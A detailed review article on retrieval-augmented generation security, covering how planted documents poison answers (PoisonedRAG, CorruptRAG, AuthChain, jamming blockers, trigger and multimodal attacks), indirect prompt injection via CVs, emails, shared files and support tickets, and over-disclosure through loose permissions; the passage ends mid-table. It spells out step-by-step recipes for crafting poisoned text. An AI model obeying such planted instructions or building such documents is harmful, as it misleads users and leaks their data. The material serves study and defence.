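# Poisoned Sources and Over-Disclosure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

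## How does a RAG system work, and where can it be attacked?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. A language model on its own has no information newer than its training data and sometimes makes up an answer when it lacks a fact. RAG addresses both weaknesses. Google's AI Overviews, Microsoft's Bing and the answer engine Perplexity apply the method to the open web. Companies apply it to their own files, so that staff can ask a question instead of searching the handbook themselves. The collection of texts a RAG system searches is called its knowledge base.

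A RAG system answers from the current contents of its knowledge base, whereas a model without retrieval answers from what it learned in training. This creates additional security problems, because a person who can write to the knowledge base can change the answers without changing the model, and a person who can only ask questions may receive text its owner meant for somebody else.

### From documents to an answer

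Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before users submit queries. Software takes in the operator's files, cleans them and cuts them into chunks, passages short enough that several fit into one prompt. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings and records which text each one represents. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* that systems using knowledge graphs often skip this step and look up linked facts directly.

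Retrieval starts when a question arrives. The system turns the question into an embedding too, and a component called the retriever scores the stored chunks against it. A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Two embeddings score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The retriever returns the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k, and only these reach the model. Usually k is tiny compared with the size of the collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of planted documents, used a k of 5 on a knowledge base of 2,681,468 texts.

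Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how much notice parental leave requires, and the question's embedding is (1, 0). The knowledge base holds three single-chunk documents: A, the leave policy, at (0.8, 0.6); B, a manager's private note about a colleague's parental leave, at (0.6, 0.8); and C, the canteen menu, at (0, 1). All the embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0. With k = 2, the model receives A and B.

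Generation is the last stage. The system pastes the retrieved chunks into a prompt with the question, and the model writes a reply. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, put the whole process in one line:

y = F(q, R(q, 𝒟), P)

Here q is the question, 𝒟 the knowledge base, R the retriever, P the operator's standing instructions, F the language model and y the answer. The formula has no term for who wrote a document or who is asking. The manager's note got through because the retriever selected documents only by their resemblance to the question. Suppose someone adds a page X, at (0.96, 0.28), that gives the wrong notice period. X scores 0.96, so the model reads X and A, with the false page ranked above the true policy.

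### One prompt for everything

The model receives the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where the engine can keep commands separate from data whatever the data contains. A language model only predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

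Developers use role tags to tell a chat model whether a passage is the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool such as a search. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They then put user tags around text written in the style of the model's reasoning. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers estimated an 85% probability that the model still represented the passage as its own reasoning, and a 2% probability that it represented it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An attacker who writes in the right style can therefore override the tags. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large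 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

A chunk also carries no built-in record of who may see it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project on highly sensitive files in SharePoint, the company's document store. Search indexes and retrieval layers have no built-in support for SharePoint's permissions, so the project's engineers copied the list of permitted users and groups into the index and filtered every query against it. The copy can go out of date, so a user who loses access to a file may still get its contents through the assistant until the next indexing run. Microsoft also warns, in its documentation for the cloud search service Azure AI Search, that each chunk in an index must carry the sensitivity label,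 or the filter will not cover it.

### Who can write and who can read

Four groups of people matter, and one person can belong to several of them.

| Who | What they can write | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Document authors | Their own documents, and so part of what the model reads | The files they have access to |
| The operator | The index, the standing instructions, the permission filters | Usually everything, including logs of questions and answers |
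| Users | Questions | Answers, and through them any chunk the retriever fetched |
| Outsiders | Web pages, wiki edits, emails or job applications that the system takes in | Public pages, and answers if the service is open to all |

The outsiders' row is the least intuitive. An outsider doesn't have to break into a knowledge base that collects its own material, because anyone can host a website or edit Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Parts of a private knowledge base may be just as open. For example, a recruitment assistant reads whatever applicants put in their CVs. Tran and colleagues treat this as the realistic case and call it insert-only access, meaning that the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones.

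The two columns correspond to two failures. If the wrong person can write, the system loses integrity, and its answers follow a poisoned document, one that someone planted or altered to change what the system says. If the wrong person can read, the system loses confidentiality through over-disclosure, which means revealing retrieved content that the recipient should not get or the task does not need. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same distinction based on what each attack requires, since poisoning requires write access while a leak requires only asking questions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add loss of availability, because planted text can also make a system refuse legitimate questions. Attackers plant this text in mostly the same ways as text meant to produce a false answer.

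Over-disclosure can happen without an attacker, as it did when the employee in the example asked an innocent question. The cause is often oversharing, which means that file permissions give access to more people than the owner intended.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) formally defines both failures. Poisoning means adding crafted documents 𝒟_poi to the knowledge base, and it succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of them for the attacker's target question. Verbatim leakage occurs if sensitive content s appears in the answer y. For near-copies, the paper uses a similarity score and a threshold.

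Both definitions are broad. Under the poisoning definition, an attack succeeds once the document is retrieved, even if the model then ignores it. The leakage definition doesn't specify who receives the information, so a doctor reading her own patient's record through an assistant would count as a leak. Xu and colleagues avoid this by tying disclosure to a policy. The system may use protected text to support an answer, but must not reveal it beyond what the policy permits.

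Arzanipour and colleagues also define a subtler leak, membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given document is in the knowledge base. In their game, a coin flip decides whether the document is included, and the attacker asks a question, sees the answer and guesses. A system is private in this sense if no attacker can do noticeably better than chance. In a hospital, just learning that a patient's file is in a certain collection may reveal the patient's illness.

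### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

A poisoned document can contain false information or instructions addressed to the model. Document X in the example states a wrong notice period in the tone of any other policy page, and the model repeats it because it is designed to answer from its sources. David C describes a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved content as if they came from its user. These instructions need not concern the answer. In the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a planted email could make the assistant send private data out, which combined an integrity failure with a confidentiality failure.

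Tran and colleagues note that the same injected text can serve as false evidence or as an instruction, depending on the mechanism. The difference matters most for defence. A model that never obeyed anything in a retrieved document would resist the CV trick but still report the wrong notice period. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise argues that separating instructions from data could block a large class of attacks on agents (AI systems that act through software tools), but that false data could still corrupt what an agent does. Conversely, a fact-checker has little to check in a command, because a command asserts nothing. Zou and colleagues add that commands are less stealthy than false evidence, because earlier studies detected them with few errors.

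Poisoning a knowledge base also differs from poisoning training data, an older attack that adds malicious examples to the data a model learns from and so alters its parameters. Zou and colleagues point out that poisoning training data is hard when the operator uses a model or retriever released by a company such as Google or Meta, since the attacker would have to compromise that release. A knowledge-base attack doesn't change any parameters. It takes effect as soon as the system indexes the poisoned document, and deleting the document and its chunks removes the source, though stored answers may remain.

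### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Researchers sort attacks by how much of the system the attacker can inspect. A black-box attack works without access to the internals of the component under attack, and a white-box attack works with it, but papers differ on the details. For Arzanipour and colleagues, a black-box attacker can query the system and see its answers, while a white-box attacker has full or partial access to the retriever's weights, the embeddings or the generator's parameters. For Zou and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, and a white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters but still cannot query the language model. Such white-box access is plausible because some systems use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, uses one by default. Tran and colleagues also describe grey-box settings between the two, in which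 the attacker might see the probabilities the model gives to each token.

Arzanipour and colleagues add a second axis, whether the attacker already knows some of the training data or the documents, which gives four types of adversary. The weakest, the "unaware observer", can only query the system and read its responses. The strongest, the "aware insider", can see the model's internals and knows some of the data. The paper's definition of poisoning depends on whether the adversary can write to the knowledge base, but neither axis covers this, so anyone reading an attack paper has to check it separately.

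Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended output. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a false answer for each and counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This method also counts replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When they judged the replies by reading them instead, the two rates differed by at most eight percentage points, and usually by less. The rate covers only the targeted questions and doesn't reflect how many documents the attacker had to plant. Other papers use the term more broadly. In the privacy studies that Bodea and colleagues reviewed, it can mean the share of attempts that make a system reveal private content or otherwise depart from its policy, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

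### The map of attack points

Arzanipour and colleagues divide the pipeline into eight steps, from the user's question to the model's response. They place poisoning at step 3, where documents become embeddings and enter the vector database, which is about right for poisoning through documents. They place leakage at step 8, where the model's response comes out, but this is too narrow. Bodea and colleagues found five places where text can leak: the source documents, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer and the user's own prompt. The table lists these leak points alongside the openings for manipulation that Xu and colleagues catalogue.

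| Stage | How an attacker can change the output | How text can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Plants or alters a document | Unprotected storage, loose internal access, personal details nobody removed |
| Vector database | Hides text that only the loading software picks up | Weak logins that expose stored chunks, or embeddings from which someone can reconstruct text |
| Retrieval | Tampers with the query or the retriever | The retriever fetches chunks the asker has no right to see |
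| Prompt and generation | Gets the model to obey a planted instruction | The model copies sensitive passages into its reply |
| Answer and logs | Lets a false answer trigger an action | Cached replies and stored prompts reach another user |

Bodea and colleagues observe that stripping personal details from the source documents may remove sensitive information very effectively, but it can degrade the embeddings and the answers built on them. Filtering later keeps answers more useful but lets sensitive text pass through more of the system first. They found no experiments that applied protections at several stages in sequence.

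Research is also lopsided, with most attack papers but few defence papers starting at the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the first point at which each attack or defence acts. Of the attack papers, 42 start with the knowledge base, 16 with extracting private content, five with manipulating retrieval and only one with text already in the prompt. That last figure undercounts attacks that use planted instructions, because Xu and colleagues count an instruction under the knowledge base if the attacker first had to insert it there. Four of the defence papers start with the knowledge base. Two of these cover tracking where documents came from, and two cover tracing a bad answer back to the passage responsible.

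## How does a planted document change an answer?

In the parental-leave example, page X reached the model because its embedding was the closest to the question's. An attacker usually has to write such a page without seeing the rest of the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues worked out how to do this in PoisonedRAG, an attack they first posted in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. Researchers still compare newer attacks with it.

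### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses a set of target questions and a false answer for each one. For example, the attacker might want a chatbot to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI, or a financial assistant to wrongly report that a company faces bankruptcy. The attacker can add N texts to the knowledge base for each question. The attacker can't read the documents already there or query the language model, but knows what users will ask.

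Zou and colleagues write this goal as an optimisation problem. In the notation used earlier, leaving out the operator's fixed instructions, the attacker looks for the planted texts 𝒟_poi that maximise:

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, 𝒟 ∪ 𝒟_poi)) = tᵢ]

M is the number of target questions, qᵢ is one of them, and tᵢ is the false answer to it. The term 𝟙[…] is 1 if the system answers qᵢ with tᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

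The attacker can't solve this directly. The usual method would be to compute how each change of wording affects the result, but that requires the language model's parameters, which the companies behind models such as GPT-4 keep secret. Even with the parameters, the computation would take a lot of computing power. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that it would also require the whole clean knowledge base, and that some steps, such as picking the most probable next word, are all-or-nothing. Methods that improve a text by following small gains don't work at such steps.

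Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two conditions that the attacker can work on one text at a time. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must be among the top-k results for its target question. Under the generation condition, a language model must give the false answer when the planted text is its only context. The generation condition only approximates the attacker's goal, since in practice the model will receive other documents too. The reasoning is that a text that produces the false answer by itself is also more likely to produce it alongside other documents.

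### Why the text has two parts

Writing a passage to meet one of the two conditions can make it fail the other. Suppose the attacker mentions the wrong notice period in a few lines about payroll, and this passage scores 0.5 against the employee's question. The manager's note B scores 0.6, so with k = 2 the model reads A and B but not the attacker's passage. If the attacker instead plants an exact copy of the employee's question, the copy scores 1, the maximum, and ranks first. But it contains no notice period, so the model takes its answer from the true policy.

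PoisonedRAG resolves the conflict by building the planted text from a retrieval part s followed by a content part c, written s ⊕ c. Page X could be built this way, with the employee's question on top and the false notice period below. That would explain its score of 0.96, which put it ahead of A and pushed B out of the top two.

The attacker first makes the content part by asking a language model, which need not be the one under attack, to write a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives a model only this passage and the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker asks for a new passage. Zou and colleagues allowed 50 attempts, but GPT-4 needed fewer than three on average.

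How the attacker makes the retrieval part depends on access to the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker simply uses the target question, because no text resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can search for the opening that brings the whole text closest to the question:

s = argmax over s′ of sim(E(q), E(s′ ⊕ c))

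E turns text into an embedding, and sim is the similarity score. The search starts from the question and swaps words for others that raise the score. The result usually looks like a string of unrelated words in front of a normal passage. Zou and colleagues also tried swapping in only synonyms, which kept the opening readable but took more than a minute per text, compared with 26 seconds for the unrestricted search and practically no time for the black-box version.

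The extra access helped the attacker very little. On the Natural Questions dataset, it raised the planted share of retrieved texts from 96% to 100%, but the success rate stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA, the success rate was 99% without the extra access and 94% in the white-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swapped words blur the text's meaning, and that a plainly worded question also helps the model connect the passage to what the user asked. Keeping the choice of retriever secret would therefore have done little to stop this attack.

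### What the original experiments found

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require the system to combine several facts, has 5,233,329 texts, also from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from web pages. The researchers took 100 questions from each set, ten at a time, and planted five texts per question.

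With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of the HotpotQA targets and 91% of the MS-MARCO targets. Before the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively. Across the study's eight models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the black-box success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. These models were current in 2023 and early 2024, and later studies have tested the attack under other conditions.

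Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. On Natural Questions, the retriever fetched bare copies of the question every time, but they produced the false answer on only 3% of targets. When the false passages were planted without the question, the retriever missed about half of them, which limited their success to 69% of targets. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone succeeded every time because they already shared enough with the questions for the retriever to find them.

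A larger knowledge base offered little protection. Black-box attacks still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the knowledge base was a copy of the English Wikipedia cut into 21,015,324 passages. The attack was less effective against an AI agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. One likely reason is that such an agent writes its own search queries, which may not match the question on the planted page.

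In the black-box version of the attack, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tests a system with a sample of ordinary questions could easily miss the attack.

The attack succeeded less often when honest documents were retrieved alongside the planted ones. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. In the example, the true policy A stays in the prompt beside X, so the prompt contains two different notice periods. If the attacker adds a second false page that scores 0.9, A drops out as well and nothing in the prompt contradicts the false notice period. Planting five texts when the system retrieves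 five has the same effect. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the 97% success rate mostly describes a model that was given almost no honest text.

### From five documents to one

Zhang and colleagues consider planting five texts per question unrealistic. For 50 Natural Questions queries, they had a language model count how many of the top five texts in a clean system supported the correct answer. For most queries, fewer than three did, so five planted texts easily outnumber them. Planting five texts also takes more effort than planting one and is easier to spot. When they allowed only one planted text per question, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 69% of the Natural Questions targets, depending on the model.

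Their own attack, CorruptRAG, presents the falsehood as a correction. The planted text starts with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. It then states that many sources still give an outdated answer, names that answer, and adds that the latest data confirm a different one. In the example, X would include the notice period from policy A and a statement that it no longer applies. The model would still receive A, but with a reason in X to discount it. Having more true documents than false ones doesn't help if the model treats all the true ones as out of date.

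This trick is hard to guard against because companies use RAG so that newer documents can override what a model learned in training. CorruptRAG's planted passage also mentions the correct answer in order to dismiss it, which was a risk. Zou and colleagues had found that PoisonedRAG sometimes failed when the planted passage happened to mention the correct answer, because the model picked it out.

The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system for it beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker can't query the language model. This requirement hardly matters for a public fact, but for an internal policy it favours people who already work at the company.

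CorruptRAG has two versions. The simpler one fills in a fixed template, which is effective but narrow. For instance, planting the false claim that we live in the 19th century changes the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the other version, a language model rewrites the template as a short factual passage so that it can also affect answers to related questions. Both versions did about equally well on the original target questions. The position of the question in the template made a bigger difference, as moving it from the start to the end cut success on Natural Questions from 97% to 78%.

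AuthChain, by Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, takes a different approach to the same problem. A single false document has to compete with other documents that agree with each other, and also with what the model learned in training. A question pasted at the top of a page also looks odd. AuthChain builds its document in three steps:

1. A language model works out what kind of answer the question calls for, which people, places or things it mentions and how they are related. It then writes a passage that gives the false answer in those terms.
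2. Another model checks that the passage covers every element and every link between them, and asks for revisions if something is missing. This took 1.3 rounds on average.
3. A further passage adds an endorsement from an institution that would plausibly know, along with a recent date.

The linked evidence from step 2 mainly helps the retriever find the document. It also gives the model a complete argument where honest sources may offer only fragments. The endorsement makes the claim more believable but helps less with retrieval. On Natural Questions, the retriever found only 65% of documents that relied on the endorsement, compared with 94% of those that combined it with linked evidence.

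Chang and colleagues tested the endorsement separately on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one, then mixed the altered documents with unaltered ones. When half the documents were correct, the altered ones misled three GPT models 32.2% of the time on average. Adding invented signs of authority raised this to 60.9%. GPT-4o showed the largest difference, with its rate rising from 2.5% to 46.1% when there were three correct documents for every false one.

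The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the models in each study. All the PoisonedRAG figures are for the black-box version.

| Attack and study | Texts planted per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | 5 | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| PoisonedRAG, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG template, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
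| CorruptRAG rewritten, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |
| PoisonedRAG, Chang and colleagues | 1 | 44–67% | 49–69% | 25–57% |
| AuthChain, Chang and colleagues | 1 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |

Comparisons are safest within a single study. Zhang and colleagues tested four GPT models, while Chang and colleagues tested three GPT models, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. Even when both teams ran PoisonedRAG with one planted text against GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, one measured 61% success and the other 25%. So the table doesn't establish that CorruptRAG is stronger than AuthChain. In a later side-by-side test on small knowledge bases, AuthChain outperformed CorruptRAG on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

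Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain under conditions less favorable to the attacker. Rewording the users' questions changed its success rate by six percentage points at most, so the attacker needs to predict what people will ask but not their exact words. Adding three rounds of related discussion before the target question had a larger effect, lowering success against GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 points on the other two datasets. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier exchanges may contain evidence for the correct answer.

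That side-by-side test comes from *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combines the two ideas. Its planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of targets, although the knowledge base for Natural Questions held fewer than 130 clean passages. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) use at most 100 words to name the correct answer and explain it away. No single attack was the most effective against all eight language models they tested.

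### Who can write to a closed knowledge base?

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get the planted text into the knowledge base. Lu and colleagues say their work does not cover whether a real system would allow this, and Chang and colleagues did not test private knowledge bases with strict access controls. A company's knowledge base, unlike the open web, is behind a login, so the attacker has to be an employee, take over an employee's account or find a way for outside text to enter.

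The one-document attacks make this much easier. Zhurekbay and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker might change one entry in an internal knowledge base but could not reliably control several coordinated documents. They list company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as possible ways in. A wiki editor may be better placed than the attackers in these papers, who can add documents but not change existing ones. Someone who edits policy A directly replaces the true notice period with the false one, and the page keeps its place in the search results. However, most wikis record who made each change, which is a drawback for the attacker.

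Planting a document is even easier on a shared drive, because employees routinely create files that colleagues can open. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues tested this in *ConfusedPilot* (2024) with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files. In their scenario, a saleswoman at a fictional company stores a false sales report where the sales director's Copilot can find it. The attack failed at first because Copilot presented the false and true figures side by side and named the author of each report, which would probably have made the director suspicious.

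The saleswoman then added a claim that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot stopped mentioning the true report. When she also asked it not to cite the document for privacy reasons, the link to her report disappeared too. These additions are planted instructions, so the attack no longer relied on false information alone. However, RoyChowdhury and colleagues also list as effective a sentence stating that the document is the most recent and other information is outdated, which is very close to CorruptRAG's correction. They also found that Copilot could keep using a false report for some time after its author had deleted it, because its index still held a copy. These worked examples on a 2024 version of one product show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

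Insiders also have the advantage of knowing what colleagues ask and what the correct answers are. An attacker needs to know the question to use PoisonedRAG, and both the question and the correct answer to use CorruptRAG. The main deterrent for insiders is the risk of getting caught, which shrinks if they can get the assistant to leave out its source.

Outsiders can get text into a retrieval index through support tickets. Companies index old tickets because they record how staff solved earlier problems. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency in which 24,099 of the 24,914 indexed chunks come from resolved tickets. *RAFT* (2026) describes a system that searches closed customer cases to help support staff with new ones. Tickets often contain text written by the person asking for help. Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, points out that companies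 often connect the help-desk service Zendesk to the issue tracker Jira, so that an incoming support email automatically becomes an internal ticket, even if the sender has no account.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports that researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated this route. An outsider submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions, and an internal assistant carried them out with a support engineer's privileges. That assistant was handling a live ticket, though. Changing later answers through an index of old tickets is harder, because someone has to resolve the ticket first and it then has to survive a clean-up. *RAGAL* classed about 30% of the candidate tickets for its application-support topics as noise or empty resolutions. But it selected tickets for usefulness, and a convincingly written false fix would look useful. Another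 obstacle is that the most valuable material was in notes by the agency's own technicians, which an outsider could influence only by misleading a technician.

Even a carefully curated collection has to accept updates. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, attacked a test system built on official guidance for UK building regulations. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 targets (22%), far below the rates in the table. The scoring was stricter, since an answer counted only if it contained the false value and omitted the correct one. The system also repeated invented amendment notices in all 18 answers that tested for them, although many still gave the correct value.

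The thesis by He argues that such collections are exposed because their operators assemble them from many sources and update them by amendment. A genuine amendment states that an earlier rule no longer applies, and so does a CorruptRAG document. Operators have to accept genuine amendments, so they can't reject a document just for making that claim and have to find out who issued it.

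## Which kinds of poisoning work, and under what conditions?

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain aim to make the system give one false answer to a question the attacker has predicted. Other attackers may want the system to refuse to answer, to misbehave whenever a certain word comes up, or to favour one side of a dispute. Most of these attacks also combine text that gets a document retrieved with text that causes the harmful output, but they depend on different conditions.

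### Refusals instead of false answers

For a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, a refusal to answer works as well as a false answer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) try to cause such refusals with a single planted "blocker" document, an attack they call jamming. Users are unlikely to suspect an attack, since language models often decline to answer anyway, and a refusal contains no factual claims to check.

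The blocker opens with the target question, as a PoisonedRAG text does, which put it in the top five more than 97% of the time. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing the rest. One was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. Another was a passage by GPT-4 Turbo suggesting that nobody knows the answer. The third was an automated search that produces a string of mostly unrelated words:

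1. The attacker puts 50 placeholder tokens after the question.
2. The attacker picks one position at random and tries 32 other tokens there, asking the system the question each time.
3. The attacker keeps the version whose reply comes closest in meaning to a chosen refusal.
4. The attacker repeats this up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the system says it doesn't know.

The search took an average of 160 rounds, or more than 5,000 edits and questions, for each target. The attack therefore works only if the system re-indexes edited documents quickly and its operator doesn't notice the traffic.

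On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the search-built blockers stopped 28% to 73% of the answers the system had given before the poisoning. The plain instruction stopped 90% in some setups when the refusal cited a lack of information, but most models were less likely to follow an instruction to refuse on safety grounds. GPT-4 Turbo's passages stopped 1% to 53%.

Blockers built for one of the six models worked on another at most 19% of the time. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and jammed 30%, 10% and 30% of answers, but they used only ten questions. They found that models with higher scores on a standard safety test were easier to jam. This is probably because the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse.

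### One document for many questions

A trigger attack needs only a word that users will include, such as a company's name. *Phantom* (2024), by Chaudhari and colleagues, introduced one such attack. The attacker looks for a document d that is close to questions containing the trigger (q⁺) and far from questions without it (q⁻):

maximise: average sim(E(q⁺), E(d)) − average sim(E(q⁻), E(d))

The rest of the document contains instructions for the model, for instance to refuse or to insult the company. BadRAG has the same aim but scores a document's similarity to triggered questions relative to its similarity to other questions, instead of subtracting one average from the other. Its documents can cause refusals by setting off the model's safety training, for example with a claim that all the retrieved material is private.

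AgentPoison, an attack designed for AI agents, also optimises the trigger. The attacker searches for a string that moves any question containing it towards the planted document. Ordinary users are unlikely to type such a string by chance, so the attacker needs a way to get it into their questions. All three attacks require access to the retriever's parameters.

An attacker can also write one passage that the retriever returns for many questions, even if those questions have no words in common. Some points in an embedding space lie close to unusually many others, an effect researchers call hubness. An attacker who finds such a point can write a passage whose embedding falls near it.

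### Attaching anything to a medical question

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "universal" in a different sense in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. Their attacker still chooses the question but can attach almost any content to it. They combined five sets of medical questions with five kinds of planted content, including invented personal details and made-up diagnoses, across three document collections and three retrievers, for a total of 225 setups. The planted document reached the top two results in 58% to 100% of cases, depending on the setup. They presented the study in 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

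They explain the result geometrically. When someone adds a text p to a question q and the two have little in common, the embedding moves roughly at a right angle to the question's own embedding:

E(q ⊕ p) ≈ E(q) + v, where E(q) · v ≈ 0

The planted document's dot product with the question therefore stays close to the question's dot product with itself. In the parental-leave example, suppose the added text moves the planted document's embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 0.7). Its dot product with the question is still 1, well above policy A's 0.8. Cosine similarity divides this by the embedding's new length, 1.22, so the planted document scores 0.82, only slightly more than A.

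Genuine documents are often much further from the question than A is. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best clean documents lay at an average angle of about 70 degrees to the medical questions (a cosine of roughly 0.34). Even a crude planted document can be closer than that. The attacker doesn't need to know the question's exact wording, since planted documents still reached the top two about 80% of the time in most setups after GPT-4 had reworded the questions.

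These figures measure retrieval, and a model might still ignore an invented diagnosis that is retrieved. For two of the retrievers, most results for the PubMed and StatPearls collections are identical to two decimal places, so the 225 setups may contain fewer than 225 independent results. Anyone can read PubMed, but getting an abstract into it usually means publishing a paper, which weakens Xian and colleagues' argument that an attacker could add text to it because it is public.

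### Opinions and images

When a question has no single right answer, an attacker can sometimes shift the model's answer without planting a falsehood, by moving documents for one side up the rankings so that the model reads mostly that side. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are attacks of this type. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, left both out of a large comparison of attacks because their performance depends heavily on the topic. They are also harder to score because there is no fixed false answer to look for.

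Other systems retrieve pairs of images and texts for a model that can read both. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that takes the picture a user will submit and plants a copy of it in the knowledge base with a false description. The system retrieves the pair because the picture matches, and the description supplies the false answer. The attack succeeded on 68% to 96% of 50 target questions, depending on the model, in a knowledge base of 481,782 pairs. But the attacker needs the user's exact picture, which is realistic for a product photo and much less so for a patient's scan.

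In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reached up to 56% success with targeted image-and-text poisoning when the attacker had restricted access. They also built a single planted item that reduced accuracy to 0% on all questions. This attack is easy to notice, so it suits sabotage better than deception. In medicine, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also covers poisoning that doesn't depend on a particular question.

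### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues' RAG Security Bench compares 13 attacks and seven defences, the strongest of which greatly reduced the system's accuracy. Five of its 15 datasets are standard question sets, and the other ten are copies of these with either five or 30 extra correct texts for each target question. In the main tests, Contriever retrieved five texts by cosine similarity and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. Judging from the retrieval scores, the researchers planted five poisoned texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, which needs only one.

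The table shows success rates for nine of the attacks on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AS uses a fixed template, and CorruptRAG-AK uses a language model to rewrite the poisoned text as a factual passage.

| Attack | Aim | Original | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
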